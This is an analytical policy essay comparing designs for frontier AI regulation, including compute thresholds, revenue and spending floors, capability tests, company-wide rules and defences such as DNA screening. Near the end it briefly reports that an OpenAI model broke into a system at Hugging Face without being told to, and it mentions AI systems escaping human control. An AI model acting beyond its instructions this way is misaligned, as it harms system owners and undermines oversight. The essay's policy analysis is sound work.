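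Exempting small companies also changes the argument about incumbents. Suppose the full duties cost $10 million a year, an invented figure that includes the independent evaluator. An exempt start-up would pay nothing, giving it an advantage over the leaders. A company that has just reached $500 million in AI revenue would pay 2% of that revenue, while one with $20 billion would pay 0.05%. The law would therefore favour the largest companies over the next tier, which includes the firms most likely to challenge them. Huxiu makes the same criticism, arguing that newcomers that cross the threshold must pay for safety staff, outside evaluation and reporting all at once, while Anthropic already has much of this in place.

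Huxiu adds that the rules could reach exempt companies indirectly. Government buyers might start asking for independent evaluations and risk reports in their tenders, and a start-up that wanted those contracts would have to produce the documents. The size test would not prevent this, although buyers could demand the same documents without any new law.

### The figure of 10^27

Sacks's comparison is less well supported. The largest publicly known run, Grok 4's, used about half of 10^27 FLOP. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and possibly less than the threshold itself.

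Sacks could still be right about some unreleased or undisclosed models, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next model will exceed 10^27. But no public evidence shows that the leading models available in late 2026 reached 10^27, and a law with that threshold would cover no model on the public record.

Sacks needs to show that models between 10^25 and the leaders' level are too weak to be dangerous, and the hundredfold ratio would not show that even if it were accurate. The best counterexample is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which probably falls in that range and in early December was only about three months behind the best public model. But Kimi is also an awkward example for Anthropic, because its developer, Moonshot, might not meet the size test, and an American law may have little power over it anyway. Amazon's Ergo suits Anthropic's argument better, since Amazon is American and almost certainly meets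 the size test.

### Whether the lower line hits Anthropic hardest

Anthropic also responds to doubts about its motives, with McCandlish saying that a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most companies. If Anthropic trains its models with less compute than rivals need for comparable ones, a threshold of 10^26 leaves out many Claude models while covering rivals' comparable ones. Lowering it to 10^25 would then add more of Anthropic's models than any other company's, and a company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for that.

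Outsiders can check only a little of this. Kaplan's disclosure gives no totals for individual models, and OpenAI and Google haven't published the figures for models of similar ability that a comparison would also need. The older evidence doesn't favour McCandlish. Only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had estimates above 10^26, and one was Claude Opus 4. At that time, a lower threshold would have added models from nearly every other large developer. This may have changed since, but so far Anthropic is the only source for that.

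Anthropic's own proposal would help only slightly. A covered company would have to name the models its safety framework applies to, which might tell the public which ones were above the threshold. Independent evaluators might see the exact compute totals, but the proposal would forbid them to disclose confidential details such as a model's cost or size.

McCandlish may be right about the number of models and still overstate the burden, because covering more of Anthropic's models would not necessarily add much work. The safety framework and the six-monthly report are duties of the company, however many of its models are above the line. Anthropic would need a new system card (a public document on a model's abilities and tests) only for a release materially more capable than its earlier models or less well protected, and it published system cards long before it proposed this.

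### A definition that keeps the category small

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in August, objected that neither figure has a strong technical basis. Maldonado cited Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030, but did not apply California's revenue floor to that number. Maldonado also argued that capable models can stay below the threshold. Techniques such as distillation, pruning (removing parts of a trained model) and quantization (storing its parameters less precisely) produce smaller models that keep much of the original's behaviour, so two models with the same abilities can fall under different rules.

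Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. The center would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly, which would keep the state, federal and European definitions from diverging. A capability definition would address the criticism that compute is a poor measure, and it would not depend on guesses about how fast methods improve.

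Maldonado asks for a definition that picks out models with dangerous capabilities and keeps the category small, but these goals may not stay compatible. If 200 models can help someone make a biological weapon, a definition based on that risk covers all 200. The category stays small only if the center compares models with the current leaders, and then a capability stops counting once enough developers have it, even though it is still just as dangerous. Maldonado closes by asking regulators to find both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks", and so assumes that these are the same models.

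OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, is vaguer about where to set the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies how it would override state laws in far more detail than how it would define or measure its thresholds, and leaves much of that definition and measurement to policymakers. This suits OpenAI, which would gain a single national law first and could negotiate its scope afterwards.

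Some OpenAI staff also debated that June whether compute thresholds should exist at all. Removing the threshold from a law like Anthropic's would have a limited effect. Any company that meets the size test can afford to use 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold mainly separates companies that train large models from those that only use them. Legislators could write that distinction into the law without specifying an amount of compute. In a law without a size test, such as the European one, removing the threshold would leave officials to assess hundreds of models one by one.

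### Common ground and disputed facts

Sacks and Anthropic agree on more than the tone of their argument suggests. Sacks accepts that some rules may be reasonable for the leading companies, and Anthropic accepts that start-ups should be exempt. Neither wants a threshold that keeps falling until it reaches small developers. The strongest argument for such a threshold is that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. Anthropic sets that argument aside by using a size test, and Sacks would set it aside too. They disagree about which large companies to include, and that depends on facts that somebody could establish.

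Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how many companies will meet both of Anthropic's conditions in, say, 2030. Sacks expects a great many and Anthropic a few, but neither has published a forecast. A useful forecast would have to define AI-derived revenue and settle whether modifying someone else's model counts as developing one.

The two sides also disagree about how dangerous a large company's model can be if it was trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Safety tests on such models would measure this far better than a ratio of training compute. The covered companies have presumably run many of these tests and could publish the results alongside the compute totals. Anthropic could go first, giving the compute total for each Claude model it released in 2026, which would also let outsiders start to check McCandlish's claim.

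## Designs that combine a threshold with other tests

Some proposals add a second test to the compute threshold, such as the developer's size or the model's measured abilities, so that legislators don't have to choose between lowering the threshold and raising it. But the second test often has the same effect as lowering or raising it. In SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, one version of the second test worked like a lower threshold and another worked like a higher one.

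The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares versions of the bill. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute to match the general performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test worked as a falling threshold. If methods improved 3-fold a year, it would have covered a training run of 10^25 operations after about two years without an amendment. The final version dropped this test and exempted models whose training compute cost $100 million or less, which works as a slowly rising threshold. At the prices estimated earlier, $100 million bought roughly 10^26 operations, and as chips get cheaper, it would buy nearly four times as many after five years.

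Under the May clause, a developer would have had to predict before training how its model would compare with one from 2024. Transformer called such a clause "a bit of a fudge" but thought an industry moving this fast sometimes needs one. An agency could help by publishing a compute figure each year. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies could challenge a federal agency's figure in court unless Congress had explicitly authorised it, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws.

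### Floors on revenue and spending

Several American proposals combine a compute threshold with a minimum company size, as California's law does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a developer that trains a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on AI training in the past year. The spending condition now excludes almost no developer that meets the compute threshold, because a single training run of that size costs about $100 million. Five years of cheaper chips would cut that cost to between $19 million and $38 million, and the condition would then exempt a company that trained one or two such models a year.

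The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold. The bill would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

Anthropic's proposal requires either high AI revenue or high research spending. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, requires both for its main duties to apply. Over the previous three years, a developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had raised and spent several billion dollars without selling a product would therefore escape those duties.

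Sums of money also go out of date. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested a revenue test of $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Less than a year later, its figure was $500 million.

The main objection to a size test is still that a small company can build a dangerous model. Supporters can reply that few do so today, but that reply weakens as training gets cheaper. In the earlier example, matching a 10^26 model three years later would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which a company far below all of these floors could afford.

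### Lighter and heavier duties

A law can also give smaller developers lighter duties instead of none. The FRONTIER Act has two main tiers, both with a compute threshold of 10^26. A developer in the lower tier must publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. The upper tier is for developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A licensed organisation also judges whether their frameworks and precautions are good enough.

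California has a similar split: a few duties apply to every developer above 10^26, but most apply only to large companies. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have narrowed the lower tier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of "frontier developer", which in California covers companies of any size.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its compute threshold and dollar amounts by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account and aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If officials found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they could leave the threshold at 10^26, but only Congress could lower it.

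A law that gave equal weight to both sides would need two compute thresholds, one that falls and triggers a short notice, and one that rises and triggers the full duties. The notice might state the model's training compute, its scores on standard benchmarks and whether the developer plans to release the parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that a notice costs $10,000 and the full duties cost $1 million. If 500 developers a year crossed the lower threshold, the notices would cost them $5 million in total, compared with $500 million for the full duties.

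Officials could receive hundreds of notices about harmless models and do nothing with them. More seriously, a leading company could train an efficient model whose compute falls between the two thresholds, and the company would then have to file only a notice. Both problems are smaller if the regulator can impose the full duties on a particular model, as the European Commission can. The regulator would use the notices to choose which models to examine, and without them it might not hear of a model until after its release.

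### A presumption that the developer can rebut

Under the European approach, crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut. This suits a low threshold, since the developer of a harmless model has a way to avoid the obligations it triggers. It also makes the developer, who knows the model best, prove that the model is harmless.

Proving harmlessness can be difficult even for a rich company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further tests would show their new models had crossed a danger threshold. A start-up with a much weaker model has an easier task, because it can show that its model performs worse than older models that have proved harmless over years of public use. A regulator could publish a list of such models and the benchmarks to use, so that a rebuttal would take days instead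 of months. This would not work for a specialised model, which may be dangerous at one task even if it is poor at general ones.

The Institute for Law & AI discusses a related idea, in which the law covers models that regulators don't yet understand. American chemical law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and a manufacturer needs permission to make anything not on it. Under a similar law for AI, a model would leave the strictest category once officials were familiar with its abilities and risks. Such familiarity is a better reason to raise a threshold than the size of a competitor's training run. But a familiar model can still be dangerous, so the law would need other duties for models whose risks are known and serious.

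### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation mainly on the developer rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties apply to the company's work as a whole.

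They argue that many dangers don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Its best model might also be a skilled autonomous agent with no special knowledge of pathogens, while an older, weaker model has that knowledge. The risk then comes from using the two together, and a rule that covers only models above a threshold may not cover the weaker one.

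A company-wide rule also spares regulators some hard questions, such as whether a failed training run counts towards the total and how large an update must be to make a new model. The company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities found in any of its models, and between reports if it made a major decision that added to the risk. It would not matter that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

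Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which a company's duties cover all its work once it has trained at least one model above 10^26. If Anthropic's largest models are above that figure, as outsiders suspect, the compromise would cover its smaller models too. It would still not cover a company that matched the leaders without crossing 10^26.

One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies could qualify that such a split would be obvious. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier piece by Ball, argues that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to cut a cost they already want to cut, whereas companies rarely try to become smaller. This is a good argument for a revenue test.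 It is weaker for a test of research spending, which is also a cost, though a leading laboratory is unlikely to give up its position to save on compliance.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They say the leading companies would still need special rules, but they admit to having no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

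Their spending figure also drifts in the same way as a compute threshold. If methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.3-fold, each dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective compute as the year before. After three years, a company that spends $900 million a year, and so stays exempt, could train a model with about 60 times as much effective compute. In terms of model ability, a fixed spending test is therefore a threshold that rises each year. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that legislators would need to revise such a test less often than a compute figure, because companies change more slowly than models. The set of leading companies probably does change slowly, but what a smaller company can build does not.

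### Triggers based on tested capability

A law can also use a capability threshold, which imposes duties when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, finds that developers' own safety policies use capability thresholds more than any other kind. ARI and Anthropic expect governments to adopt a capability threshold eventually.

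President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave US agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA's director, rather than a civilian regulator, makes the final decision about each model. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", and Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, expects the definition to emerge from the classified process. If so, a developer would struggle to predict whether its next model qualified. Secrecy has some justification, since published tests would show attackers what to look for and let developers train models on the answers.

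*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative test that defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would cover an efficient model regardless of its training compute. But an open-weight model that is six months behind today will leave the category once it is more than a year behind, even though people can still download it. Like the definition Maldonado wants, this one measures ability directly but still requires a choice between a rising and a falling threshold.

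Capability tests come too late to trigger duties during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the tests can also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, if finding one brings new legal duties. ARI distrusts companies' own safety policies for a similar reason, saying each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its commitments in the past two years.

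Aviation shows what can happen when companies certify themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, a model whose two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had approved 96% of the plane's parts on the regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

Outside testers are the usual remedy, though the Carnegie Endowment says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest measuring general ability with an index that includes private benchmarks, which are harder to game. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes minimum standards for all companies, because each has set its own danger levels with little justification. The proposal would translate the companies' differing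 descriptions of these levels into numbers an auditor can check.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally go further and have outside assessors estimate each company's total risk, with a legal limit on that risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. They admit that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

Testing every model would also produce many false alarms. Suppose developers release 500 models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test would find nine dangerous models and flag about 25 harmless ones. If a compute threshold first reduced the 500 models to 50, eight of them dangerous, the test would find about seven dangerous models and flag about two harmless ones. Testing costs would fall by 90%, but regulators would miss about three dangerous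 models instead of one. These numbers are invented, but any filter placed before a test involves a similar tradeoff.

Most specialists accept that trade-off. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk have different functions and can't replace one another. Heim and Koessler describe the European system in similar terms: codes of practice sort the models above the compute threshold by their abilities.

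*Beyond Training* (2026) also treats compute as a first filter but recommends that monitoring continue after release. It lists four ways to get leading abilities from a model below a training compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that has already been trained, and using more compute when the model answers. No duty in the laws it surveys depends on how much compute a model uses to answer.

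### Four developers

Four invented developers show how the designs differ:

- A is a leading laboratory whose model took 10^27 operations to train, the largest run anywhere.
- B is a leading laboratory whose equally capable model took 6 × 10^25.
- C is a foreign company whose open-weight model took 2 × 10^25 and is six months behind.
- D is a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a harmless model that took 5 × 10^24.

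Assume that A and B each earn billions and spend billions on research, while C earns $200 million and spends $300 million. Also assume that D's model is more than a year behind the best and that the law applies to foreign companies.

| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Spared |
| Threshold that has fallen to 3 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered needlessly |
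| A tenth of the largest run, now 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Spared |
| 10^25 and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Covered | Missed | Spared |
| Company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered | Missed | Spared |
| Tested ability within a year of the best | Covered after training | Covered after training | Covered after training | Spared, once tested |

The fixed threshold and the one tied to the largest run give the same results here only because A's run is exactly ten times 10^26. If A's next run used 4 × 10^27, the relative threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26, and B could use six times as much compute as before without crossing it. If A had used only 10^26, the relative threshold would have been 10^25, which would have covered B and C but not D.

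The fallen threshold covers every developer it should, but it also covers D. If the full duties cost $1 million a year, D would spend 5% of its revenue examining a model that can do no serious harm. A rebuttable presumption would reduce that cost, as would a two-level system in which D only had to file a notice.

Both size tests sort A, B and D correctly. They miss C because they measure the company, and a company with modest revenue can build a model only six months behind the frontier. The revenue test would cover C if it belonged to a large conglomerate and the law counted affiliates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Company accounts are easy to measure but are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Tested ability is a better guide but is harder to measure.

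The capability test is the most accurate if it works, but somebody has to test D's model before D can be exempted. General benchmarks are a cheap first step, since outsiders can often run them once a model is public. Only models that score close to the leaders would then need the expensive tests for biological or hacking ability.

A plain threshold of 10^25, with no size test, would also sort all four correctly. This is a point in Europe's favour, but the advantage would not last, because C's model took only four times as much compute as D's. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a new developer could match C's model with 5 × 10^24 operations in about 15 months. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it would take six months. A model as capable as C's could then take as much compute as D's harmless one, and no compute threshold could separate them.

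### Defending against what has spread

Even a law that covers C may have little effect on it. C can ignore a foreign regulator, and nobody can recall its model once people have downloaded it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on accepting supervision. That would give governments some influence over C's next model, though not if C can buy good enough chips elsewhere. The paper also proposes raising the compute threshold over time so that it covers only a small number of systems.

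If the threshold rises, other measures must protect people from the capabilities it no longer covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan call for massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Anthropic devotes the second half of its framework to measures that work wherever a dangerous model comes from. One would require companies that make custom DNA to check orders for hazardous sequences and verify the customers who want them. It would also apply to manufacturers of machines that let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories.

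Such screening would miss an attacker who obtained a pathogen from nature or a laboratory, and it might fail to recognise a new design. Anthropic therefore also wants governments to watch for outbreaks of unknown diseases and to stockpile respirators for essential workers. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth paying for even if AI adds little to the danger.

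For cyberattacks, Anthropic wants to fund the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each within seven days. It would also pay for engineers to help water companies, regional hospitals and school districts, which often can't defend themselves. The June executive order takes some steps in this direction. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) report in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and gives state and local authorities more access to defensive AI tools.

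The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Laws on misuse put no burden on honest developers and apply no matter which model the criminal used. But prosecution mostly comes after the harm is done, and it does little to deter attackers whom police can't identify or reach. These laws also don't help when a model breaks into a system without being told to, as OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face.

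Timing is the main weakness of relying on defence. Anthropic says that the most important of these defences take years to build, far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models. Legislators could allow for this by letting the threshold rise only once particular defences are in place. Before each increase, an official would have to find, for example, that DNA screening is in force or that hospitals have replaced software that no longer receives security updates.

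Defenders of a quickly rising threshold would object that one slow programme could keep hundreds of developers under supervision for years. A legislator could partly answer this by keeping only the duty to test for the capability in question. This approach suits biological and cyber threats, for which governments know roughly what to build. Anthropic says that plans for handling AI systems that escape human control are much less developed, so an official would have little basis for approving a higher threshold for that danger.
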